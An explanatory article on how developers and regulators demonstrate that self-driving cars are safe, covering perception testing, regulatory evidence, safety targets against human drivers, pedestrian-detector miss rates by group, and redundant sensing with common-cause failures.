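# Showing that a self-driving car is safe: perception tests, disengagements, rare situations and miles driven

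## What has to be shown, and why learned software makes it hard

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions, with no human watching the road. Robotaxis and driverless trucks run on such systems. The industry leader, Waymo, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and by August 2026 had passed 200 million driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

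Before a vehicle like this carries the public, its developer has to argue that it is safe enough, and usually a regulator has to decide whether to accept the argument. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of software and electronics in cars, defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must likewise find that a system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury before it permits commercial service. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, points out that the Californian rules leave "unreasonable risk" undefined, so someone has to choose a level of risk. Showing that a system stays below that level is a separate problem, and it is harder than for ordinary car software because engineers train the most important parts of an ADS on data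 instead of writing them line by line.

### From sensors to brakes

In a hypothetical case, a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h down a two-lane street in heavy rain. Forty metres ahead, in the same lane, a cyclist in a dark poncho is riding at 18 km/h. The gap closes at about 9 metres a second, so the car would reach the bicycle in four and a half seconds. If the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm for a wet road, it uses up about 10 metres of the gap before it slows to the cyclist's speed. The software therefore has a little over three seconds to turn raw sensor readings into a brake command. If the cyclist first appears in those readings at 15 metres instead of 40, the software has about half a second.

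The readings come from several kinds of sensor. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each kind does on the company's cars. Cameras pick up colour and writing, such as on traffic lights and street signs. Lidar bounces laser light off objects to measure their distance and three-dimensional shape. Radar measures velocity and works through heavy rain and fog that obscure a camera's view. In the example, the camera image is a grey blur, but the radar still picks up an echo from something moving at 5 metres a second.

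Detection picks out the part of this data that belongs to an object. Classification gives the object a type, distinguishing a bicycle with a rider, for example, from a roadside sign or the spray behind a lorry. Tracking links detections over time, even when they are intermittent, into a single object with a speed and a direction. Together these steps make up perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into a description of the vehicle's surroundings.

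Prediction comes next in the classical chain that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes. It forecasts where surrounding road users will go over several seconds. The cyclist may ride straight on or swing out around a flooded drain. Planning then decides where the car goes and how fast, in this case slowing down and staying behind the cyclist. Control converts the planned path into steering, throttle and brake commands. An early mistake affects every later stage. If classification labels the cyclist a sign, prediction forecasts no movement, and the planner may hold the car's speed. Engineers therefore count both missed objects and detections of objects that aren't there.

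Practically every current system learns detection and classification through training. Engineers give a neural network many labelled examples and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, rather than writing rules for what a cyclist looks like. Prediction is also mostly learned. Tracking often combines learned parts with older statistical filters, and control is still mostly conventional engineering. Planning relied on hand-written rules for a long time, and its design has changed the most.

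### Modular and end-to-end designs

A modular system keeps these steps as separate components, so an engineer can ask which one failed. But separating them can make planning worse. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that developers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that the planner may receive a summary that leaves out useful information. For example, "bicycle, 40 metres, 5 metres a second" leaves out the rider's glance over the shoulder.

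In the narrow sense, end-to-end driving means that one network maps sensor data straight to steering and speed. Guan and colleagues find the term overloaded, since many recent research systems described as end-to-end keep maps, object lists or similar structure inside the network. These systems still count as end-to-end because training optimises the whole network for the final driving behaviour.

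Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are taking the end-to-end approach in 2026, Tesla with cameras alone. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has conceded that the company's earlier modular software was much easier to debug. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes him as saying that the trouble with it was that "codifying human values was really difficult". Waymo rejects pure end-to-end systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that they could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios notes that Waymo has an interest in saying so, because a high bar favours the company with the longest head start.

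Waymo's and Wayve's designs differ less than their rhetoric suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two learned components that work side by side. A fast one fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, and a slower vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, handles unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a third component that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. In training, the error signal passes back through all three. This makes the system end-to-end as Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov prefers to use the term, for a way of training rather than a particular layout. Wayve's diagram of its own system includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details about it.

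Waymo's layout gives engineers an intermediate result they can use as evidence. They can compare the list of objects with what was really on the street and see whether the cyclist is there. A network that outputs only a path provides no such list, and even a good path may have had little to do with the cyclist. Waymo also runs a separate validation layer on board, which checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. This is a sensible backstop, but Waymo describes the layer as itself AI-based, so somebody has to show that it works too.

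### Why ordinary verification does not carry over

Carmakers already have a method for showing that software is safe, set out in the standard ISO 26262. Engineers identify the hazards, set a safety goal for each, and refine the goals step by step into requirements exact enough to program, checking each new description against the one before. Then they test the finished code against those requirements, first in small units and later as a whole. The method is called the "V model" because diagrams show the refinement going down one side of a V and the testing going up the other. The checks that *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) cites from the standard include code inspection and measures of how much of the code the tests have exercised.

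All this presupposes a complete description of correct behaviour. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that rules can only partly specify human categories such as "pedestrian", so examples have to supply the rest. "Cyclist" is no easier to define, because each correction to the definition tends to create another exception. For example, "a person on two wheels" also fits a motorcyclist, and it leaves out the rider of a tricycle and a parent pushing a bicycle with a child on the saddle.

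Partial rules help. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests, for example, that software can reject any "pedestrian" taller than nine feet. It also recommends running several recognisers built on different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them flags a possible failure. These measures catch some absurd outputs and some misses, but they cannot establish that the system will detect the next cyclist, because every recogniser may fail for the same reason, such as rain.

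The training data can't replace the missing specification either. A rule such as "brake whenever the gap falls below the stopping distance" covers every gap and speed, including combinations nobody has tried, whereas a training set is a finite list of cases with answers attached. Doing well on those cases proves little, because the network was trained to do so, and a fresh set of test images shows only how it behaves on those images. Predicting its behavior on the road from these samples is a statistical inference, which holds only as far as the road resembles the samples. Salay and Czarnecki warn that a network can learn to rely on incidental details of its training data, that dangerous cases are often rare and therefore scarce in the data, and that road conditions can drift away from those in the data over time.

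Reading the network instead is hardly an option, because it consists of millions of numbers and an inspector cannot point to the ones that represent "wheel". Salay and Czarnecki assessed which verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 still apply, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the methods of each kind no longer apply. Without readable code, three quarters of the verification methods no longer apply, but almost all the testing methods still do. Testing therefore has to supply some of the evidence that used to come from inspection.

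The standard's definition of a hazard is also too narrow for the rain example. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a car can miss the cyclist with every part working because its sensors and training were not good enough for the conditions. When Salay and Czarnecki wrote, a companion standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" was in preparation to cover such cases, but they found that it did not cover how engineers develop the software itself.

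Changes to learned software are also harder to check. In a conventional program, an engineer who edits one function can trace which other parts depend on it. Retraining a neural network adjusts numbers that it uses for many different inputs at once. Extra examples of cyclists in rain may fix that problem but degrade the handling of motorcycles at dusk, and the developer couldn't tell this from the edit itself, so everything has to be tested again. Waymo describes such a cycle, in which software flags poor driving in the fleet's logs, the company generates better alternatives as training data, the simulator tests the result, and release follows only after an internal safety review. A record of safe miles is therefore evidence about the version of the software that drove them, and how far it applies to the next version is debatable.

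### Who must watch the road

What a developer has to show also depends on the job the software takes over. The engineering society SAE International sorts driving features into levels in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and many places use these levels in their laws. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish the levels by who must watch the road.

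| Level | Who must watch the road | Who acts when the system reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The human driver, throughout | The human driver |
| 3 | The system, while it is engaged | A person in the driver's seat, on request |
| 4 | The system, within stated conditions | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a human could drive | The system |

Level 2 is driver assistance: the software steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road throughout. An ADS begins at Level 3. The levels describe who does what, and a higher level doesn't mean better software. Similar software could run in a Level 2 car and a Level 4 robotaxi. If it fails to detect a cyclist, the developer of the Level 2 car can rely on the driver to notice, though the driver may not. The robotaxi has no driver to catch the error, so its system must detect the cyclist itself.

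The "stated conditions" are the roads, speeds, weather and times in which a system is designed to drive, together called its operating domain, or operational design domain in the standards. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to declare this domain and to certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it. The declaration changes what the developer has to show. If the domain excludes heavy rain, the developer does not need evidence about cyclists in heavy rain, but must show that the system recognises heavy rain that starts mid-trip and then does something safe. Recognising the rain is a separate perception problem.

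That something, called the fallback, can be a person at Level 3. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a snowstorm, in which the system may alert the driver to resume driving. At Level 4 the system has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. Regulators call the result a "minimal risk condition", which the December 2025 draft of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. Some risk remains, because a car that stops in a live lane in pouring rain is an obstacle, so a developer needs evidence about where its vehicles stop as well as whether they do. Remote assistance, in which a distant person responds to the vehicle's requests for guidance but does not steer it, may get a stuck car moving again.

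### Three stages of evidence

Before release, the developer produces nearly all the evidence, through perception tests on recorded data, simulated drives and runs on closed tracks. Who checks it depends on the place. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving. They require audited safety management and proof that test environments, including simulators, are credible, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules set no single pass mark and relied on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In the United States, the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, has for nearly a decade invited developers to publish voluntary self-assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on. In California, a safety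 case is compulsory. The state's DMV evaluates it and, according to Covington, may bring in outside experts.

Supervised road tests come second. A paid safety driver sits in the test vehicle and takes over when needed, while the company logs what happens. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires light vehicles to complete at least 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before a company may apply for commercial deployment. For heavy vehicles, each minimum is 500,000 miles. The company counts the miles and reports collisions, hard braking and system failures to the DMV, which reviews the reports. When a safety driver is at the wheel, the results reflect the software and the person together, so showing what the software would have done alone takes further argument.

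The third stage begins with deployment. Waymo maintains that no amount of simulation or driving with a test driver can replicate what a vehicle meets when it is fully in charge. If that is right, regulators have to give permission before the most informative evidence exists, which is a good reason to keep requiring reports afterwards. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA under the Standing General Order, a federal order covering both automated driving and driver assistance, and must also report safety defects. California's Public Utilities Commission has separate requirements for robotaxi companies. Most of this record still comes from the companies. Police are one outside source. Since July 2026, Californian officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. The DMV can then limit a fleet's size,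 speed, area or permitted weather, or revoke the permit.

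## Choosing the level of safety to be shown

Laws, standards and public consultations use four main targets, and a system can meet one of them while missing another.

The simplest target compares the system with the drivers already on the road. When the law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland advised the British government on automated vehicles, they consulted on three standards, one of which was "overall, safer than the average human driver", according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). This is a fairly low standard because the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or half asleep. About 30% of American road deaths in 2024 were in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). Excluding those deaths lowers the rate from 1.19 to 0.83 per 100 million miles.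 A system could therefore have a death rate 20% below the average and still be deadlier than sober human driving.

Britain set a higher bar in section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. *Statement of safety principles* (2024) requires the transport secretary to write principles aimed at making the vehicles' safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. In June 2026 the Department for Transport proposed choosing "equivalent", the lowest level the Act allows. It argued that nobody has defined a higher level, and that a British standard stricter than the United Nations rules would delay deployment. The draft UN rules also require safety at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver".

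This driver is harder to define. People who responded to the department mostly listed behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law. For automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete definition, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. The British draft turns the idea into ten principles of behaviour, on the assumption that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will also be as safe. But software could drive smoothly and legally for weeks and then miss something that no careful human would miss.

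ISO 26262 defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", and California uses the same test. The definition doesn't refer to human drivers, so a regulator can refuse a vehicle that is safer than human drivers on average but has a known, avoidable fault. The drawback is that two regulators could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) used the phrase "positive balance of risk". According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission called automated driving an ethical imperative if the systems cause fewer accidents than human drivers. That is close to the average-driver target, but a balance of risk can also account for severity, so a fleet with more scraped bumpers but far fewer deaths could plausibly pass.

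### Deaths, injuries and crashes per mile

Every comparison with human drivers needs a human rate, which depends on the outcome counted. The latest year for which NHTSA gives deaths, injuries and police-reported crashes together is 2024, when Americans drove 3,294 billion miles. The crash rate and the last column of the table are calculated from NHTSA's counts by division.

| Outcome, United States, 2024 | Number | Per 100 million miles | Miles per outcome |
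|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 39,254 | 1.19 | 84 million |
| People injured | 2.42 million | 74 | 1.4 million |
| Police-reported crashes | 6.18 million | 188 | 533,000 |

In 10 million miles of average American driving, about 0.1 people die, 7 are injured and the police record 19 crashes. Driving that distance therefore gives a developer some evidence about crashes, a little about injuries and almost none about deaths. Even a fleet twice as deadly as the average would have nearly an 80% chance of covering it without a death, so proving that a fleet meets a target for deaths takes far more miles.

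Deaths may not follow the same pattern as minor crashes, so a system could halve the number of minor crashes without halving the number of deaths. In 2024 deaths fell by 4.3% while police-reported crashes rose slightly, though the rise was within the margin of error. Deaths also have their own causes. Besides the share linked to alcohol, 29% occurred in speeding-related crashes, and among car and light-truck occupants who died and whose restraint use was known, nearly half were not wearing a seat belt.

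Minor crashes are also harder to count. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, includes crashes that nobody reported to the police and puts the 2024 total at 13.1 million, more than twice the official figure. A robotaxi company that records every minor crash will therefore look bad when compared with police records. Most crashes also involve more than one vehicle. The 6.18 million police-reported crashes involved about 10.9 million vehicles, which works out to 188 crashes but 332 vehicles in crashes per 100 million miles. If a company divides the number of crashes its cars were in by their mileage and compares the result with 188, an average fleet will seem 77% worse than human drivers.

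The fatality rate for human drivers also changes over time. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) puts deaths at 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.38 in 2021. The agency's estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), though the rate for the first half of a year is usually lower than the full-year rate. A target based on human drivers therefore needs to specify a date, because a system 10% safer than the average driver of 2021 would be 13% more dangerous than the average driver of 2025.

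Partly because of such problems, the Department for Transport decided against a numerical target. It expects British trials to be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. It adds that safety varies between types of road, that some police forces' collision data are unreliable, and that crash statistics become available too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle.

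### The case for deploying early

A regulator must also decide how much better than human drivers a system has to be, whichever outcome it counts. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by David Groves and Nidhi Kalra of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, makes the best-known argument for a low threshold. They compared a policy of allowing automated vehicles on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model, documented in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), lets the vehicles' safety change over time. They ran it under hundreds of assumptions about the future.

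Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the 10% policy saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of these futures over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years. The long-run difference was sometimes small, but in some cases it exceeded half a million lives.

Early release saves lives in two ways. The cars prevent some deaths as soon as they replace human drivers, and their miles supply data that should make later versions better. By a rough calculation, automated cars covering a tenth of American mileage in 2024 would have prevented about 390 deaths if they were 10% safer than human drivers, and about 3,500 if they were 90% safer. Most of the lives saved would therefore come from better cars driving more miles, so the case for early release is strongest if it makes those cars available sooner.

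Improvement is likely but not guaranteed. Retraining can make a network worse at one task while improving it at another, and a company may lose interest or run out of money before its system gets much beyond 10%. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's peer-reviewed finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. This shows that one company has got far past 10%, but a regulator can learn little from it about a newcomer.

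Nobody can confirm a 10% improvement before release. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites an earlier RAND estimate that showing a car is safer than human drivers takes billions of miles, and more when the improvement is small. In practice, then, the policy is to release the car when its developer believes it is 10% safer, and the developer may be wrong. A car that seems 75% safer can fall well short of that estimate and still be safer than human drivers, but one that seems 10% safer has very little room for error. This doesn't refute the RAND result, but it is a good reason to start with small fleets and expand as the evidence comes in.

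### How safe the public wants the cars to be

Early deployment also depends on people accepting the cars and continuing to accept them after the first deaths. Shariff and colleagues asked 873 Americans how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in one. Only 11% would accept a car that was 10% safer.

Much of this stems from how people see their own driving. The typical respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated themselves more highly wanted the car to be safer. Because some respondents may have misunderstood that scale, the researchers asked a second sample of 896 Americans to rank themselves against other drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of them.

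In a third study, run online in 2018 with 1,925 people, participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. The researchers told half the participants that most people overrate themselves. This lowered those participants' self-ratings by 12 percentile points and made them less demanding of human drivers, but had no significant effect on what they demanded of the cars.

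In a separate 2018 survey, the figure was four to five times as safe as human driving, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. That means 75% to 80% fewer deaths, or roughly 0.24 to 0.30 per 100 million miles, based on the 2024 American death rate. The result surprised Liu, the Tianjin University researcher who discussed it with ASIS, because some regulators had suggested that twice as safe might be enough.

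These numbers are a weak basis for a legal threshold. Respondents were judging hypothetical cars at a time when few of them could have ridden in a real one. Being willing to ride in a self-driving car also differs from being willing to allow it on the road. More recent British workshops, commissioned by the Department for Transport, found moderate support for the "careful and competent" standard. Support increased once participants understood that this standard was higher than the average driver's.

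The surveys are more worrying for the RAND argument, because releasing a car early when it is 10% safer saves few lives if few people will ride in it. A backlash could also delay better cars. Shariff and colleagues cite American Automobile Association polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, shortly after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They also describe an experiment in which participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. If people judge cars the same way, a death caused by the software may matter more to them than several deaths it prevents.

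### When the average hides who is hurt

The RAND comparison counts total deaths, so driverless cars can come out ahead even if they cause new kinds of harm, as long as the old kinds fall by more. The people who suffer the new harm may not consider this an improvement. In an invented example, human drivers injure 100 people over a certain distance in a city. A driverless fleet injures 20 over the same distance, but its perception system is poor at detecting cyclists in the rain.

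| People injured (invented figures) | Human drivers | Driverless fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 90 | 10 | −89% |
| Pedestrians | 6 | 2 | −67% |
| Cyclists | 4 | 8 | +100% |
| Total | 100 | 20 | −80% |

The fleet has a much better injury record than the average human driver. It probably also has a positive balance of risk, even allowing for injured cyclists and pedestrians being more likely to die than injured car occupants. If each group's ratio of deaths to injuries matched the 2024 national figure, the fleet would still cause about 70% fewer deaths.

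It is much less clear that the fleet is as safe as a careful and competent driver. It causes very little harm in total, but a careful driver would not injure twice as many cyclists as an average one. One principle in the British draft is to avoid any "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", and a doubling looks disproportionate, although the draft gives no figure. The principles are considerations for the minister to weigh, so even a disproportionate increase would not mean automatic refusal. Under "absence of unreasonable risk", the answer might depend on whether the developer knew about the fault and could have fixed it. The risk would be hard to call reasonable if a software update or a ban on driving in heavy rain would remove it.

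Averages can hide rising harm to particular groups when humans drive, too. According to NHTSA, the number of people injured on American roads fell slightly in 2024, but injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and others outside motor vehicles rose by 5.7%. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports that total deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025, while cyclist deaths rose by 4%, to 1,148. The obvious remedy is to publish results by group, as Waymo does. The Department for Transport quotes Waymo's claims of 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists.

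But separate figures take longer to become informative. In the invented city, the drop from 100 injuries to 20 is too large to attribute to chance. Eight injured cyclists where human drivers would injure four could still be chance, since a fleet no worse than human drivers would injure eight or more about 5% of the time. The crash record can therefore show the overall benefit well before it shows the harm to cyclists. A developer who wants to find the fault before it hurts people has to test how well the system detects cyclists, in the rain as well as in good weather.

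## Testing the perception component

Engineers test perception on its own by comparing the software's description of a scene with one that people have checked. They decide which objects the software must detect, how far away and how soon. They collect recordings in which every road user is marked, run the software on them, and measure misses, false alarms, position errors and delay. They should base the limits for these measurements on what the car needs in order to stop in time.

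### From braking distance to requirements

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, on a wet road, and a pedestrian is standing in its lane. If the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it takes 24 metres to stop. If perception needs half a second of images to confirm the pedestrian, and planning and brake pressure take another 0.3 seconds, the car travels 11 metres before the brakes act, for a total of 35 metres.

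The basic 35 metres needs a few allowances added to it. The software may place the pedestrian half a metre too far away, and the pedestrian may step towards the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, calculate the second allowance in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A standing pedestrian who speeds up for half a second at 2 metres per second squared, then stops at the same rate, covers 50 centimetres. With both allowances and a 2-metre margin, the software has to detect the pedestrian at about 38 metres. If it detects them only at 25 metres, the car hits them at about 33 km/h. At 70 km/h, the basic distance rises from 35 metres to 63.

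To decide how often the software may fail to detect a pedestrian in time to brake, a developer needs a risk target and an estimate of how often people enter the car's path. As an example with invented figures, if the target allows one pedestrian collision per 10 million miles and someone enters the car's path every 10,000 miles, perception may fail in at most one encounter in 1,000. The estimate of how often people enter the car's path is a guess until someone counts these encounters.

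*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually complete example of such requirements. SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system for avoiding pedestrians, and it runs only in a simulator. When its radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if it finds one. The team checked the four-second threshold against braking distances at various speeds. Within 50 metres, the network may miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images. Within 80 metres, it may raise at most one false alarm per thousand images and must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. It must process at least ten images a second.

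The team adapted its limits from earlier research and a worked example in published guidance, then checked them in tests. It did not derive the 7% limit from a risk calculation. SMIRK also assists a human driver, who can still brake for a pedestrian it misses, so a robotaxi would need a much stricter limit.

A limit on single images can also hide how the misses are distributed. A 7% miss rate could mean that the software loses every pedestrian for an occasional frame, which hardly matters, or that it never detects 7% of pedestrians. SMIRK therefore also requires that, in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the network miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

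### A test set that covers the operating domain

SMIRK's operating domain is limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. The team still generated 4,928 simulated runs with pedestrians, combining eight human figures with different speeds, directions and distances. Another 100 runs used cones, spheres and other simple shapes that the car should not brake for. The team's rules for the data required it to include, among other things, every distance from 10 to 100 metres, all viewing angles and partly hidden pedestrians.

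The team then split the data by figure, training the network on three adults. Engineers who had not built the network ran the final test on three new figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a random split would have put the same figure in both the training and test sets and inflated the score.

Testing for real roads requires far more data. Four kinds of weather, three light levels, four types of road user and four distance bands already make 192 combinations. Each combination needs many different road users, because a detector that misses 1% of cyclists would still detect all of 300 cyclists about 5% of the time. Detecting all 300 therefore supports, at most, the claim that the detector misses under 1%. Testing 300 in each combination takes 57,600 different road users, since a thousand frames of one cyclist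 provide little more evidence than one frame.

Public datasets cover bad weather and children poorly. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues combined four sets of street images to test pedestrian detectors. Among the images whose weather they could judge, 277 showed rain and 3,800 did not. Fog and snow were too rare to test. Of the 20,115 pedestrians they labelled by age, 591 were children.

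A developer can fill such gaps by driving in the rain on purpose, staging scenes on a closed track or using a simulator. Borg and colleagues noticed in their own data, however, that a simulated scene contains only what somebody puts there, so it includes few of the odd objects that the network might mistake for a person. All of these methods cover only the conditions that somebody thought to list. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, treats unknown conditions as a separate problem.

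### Which pedestrians the detectors miss

Li and colleagues ran eight widely studied detectors on their images, four designed for objects in general and four for pedestrians. They left out people who were heavily hidden or less than 50 pixels tall, so the remaining cases were easier. They counted a pedestrian as missed if the detector's box did not sufficiently overlap the hand-drawn one.

| Images and detectors | Adults missed | Children missed |
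|---|---|---|
| All images, average of eight detectors | 23.8% | 43.9% |
| Daytime, average of eight | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| Night, average of eight | 37.7% | 63.2% |
| All images, Faster R-CNN alone | 5.2% | 26.1% |

Faster R-CNN was among the best of the eight detectors at finding adults, but it missed children five times as often as adults. A developer who looked only at the overall score would hardly notice this, because children made up 3% of the pedestrians. The gap between children and adults was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The night-time figures are the least reliable, because the published percentages imply that only 71 of the children appeared in night images.

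Size probably explains much of this. Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tended to have small boxes. A child 1.1 metres tall at 40 metres is as tall in the image as a 1.75-metre adult at 64 metres. If size is the whole explanation, the detector will eventually find the child, but later than it finds an adult, and the braking example shows the consequences of a late detection. The study scored single images, but a test that records the distance of first detection could show whether size is the whole explanation.

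The other gaps were smaller. Detectors missed women 1.2 percentage points more often than men, which could be chance, but at night the gap grew to 3.4 points and was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors. Average miss rates for lighter and darker skin differed by less than half a point, but three of the general detectors missed lighter-skinned pedestrians significantly more often, the reverse of an earlier finding cited in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025). That newer study tests eight detection methods by the pedestrian's pose and by how much of the body is hidden, and also finds gaps related to pose.

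The study shows why a developer should report results by group and make a special effort to record children, especially at night. Its results don't give the miss rate of a robotaxi on the road, because the detectors were publicly available models that worked on single camera images, without lidar, radar or tracking.

### Why average precision is a poor safety measure

Researchers usually rank detectors by average precision. A detector gives each reported object a confidence score, and engineers set a threshold below which the software ignores the report. A lower threshold catches more real objects but usually lets in more false alarms. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Average precision summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall across all thresholds in one number, where 1 is perfect. Benchmarks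 then average this number over object types.

A car runs at one threshold, so its performance at the others doesn't matter. The score also weights every object of a type equally. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that missing a distant parked car lowers the score as much as missing one that is braking hard just ahead. Detecting a vehicle that isn't there lowers the score by about the same amount whether the error is directly in front of the car or 30 metres behind it.

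Scoring frame by frame also misses tracking failures, in which the software may detect a person in most frames but fail to follow them as one moving object. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, where Uber's test car kept reclassifying a pedestrian before it hit and killed her.

Philion and colleagues propose measuring how much a detector's errors change the car's plan. They train a neural planner on recorded driving to predict where a car is likely to go over the next few seconds, given the map and the surrounding objects. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then measure how much the two predictions differ. This measure, called the planning KL-divergence (PKL), is zero if the detector is perfect and close to zero if it only misses a car in a distant car park. In scenes where PKL and standard scores ranked the severity of errors differently, people agreed with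 PKL 79% of the time.

But a change of plan isn't always dangerous. A slight swerve within an empty lane may alter the path as much as a swerve towards a cyclist. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) similarly objects that PKL leaves out the surroundings and often misjudges how serious an error is. The paper describes a narrower measure, support distance error, which captures how errors in an object's shape affect driving. PKL scores also depend on the chosen planner, so the same detector could get a different score after the planner is updated.

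Some evidence also favours the ordinary scores. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compares detectors' scores on several measures with how well a simulated car drove using each detector. A planner-based measure had a correlation of 0.78 with the driving score, but average precision had a clearly stronger one. The best predictor was the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size and other properties. The experiment used one planner and a fairly crude driving score.

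A car whose detector is more accurate on average will usually drive better on average, so average precision is sensible for choosing between two detectors. But a safety argument needs the rate of rare, dangerous errors, which average precision doesn't measure because most of the errors it counts are harmless. The direct measure is how often the software fails to confirm a road user in the car's path before the required distance, broken down by type of road user and conditions. *What should AI see?* (2022) adds that the acceptable rate depends on the whole system, because a planner can compensate for some perception errors.

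### Two sensing systems and a shared failure

Confirming a very low failure rate takes an enormous amount of testing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore propose separate sensing systems, such as one using cameras and another using radar and lidar. The car then misses something only if both systems fail at once, so if their errors are roughly independent, each system needs only a modest validation set.

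*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) sets a target of no more than one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours. If each of two independent systems fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that both fail in a given hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. A hundred test cars driving eight hours a day would take about two weeks to drive 10,000 hours and about 34 years to drive 10 million.

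The multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. Dense fog can degrade cameras and lidar together. Both networks can also miss people in wheelchairs if annotators left them unlabelled in the training data. The table shows what happens when a small share of each system's failures has a common cause and so affects both at once.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Average time between joint failures | Improvement over one system |
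|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours | 10,000 times |
| 0.1% | 9.1 million hours | 900 times |
| 1% | 990,000 hours | 99 times |
| 10% | 100,000 hours | 10 times |

If the two systems share even one failure in a thousand, they miss the target. If they share one in a hundred, the second system still helps a great deal, but 99% of the expected gain is lost.

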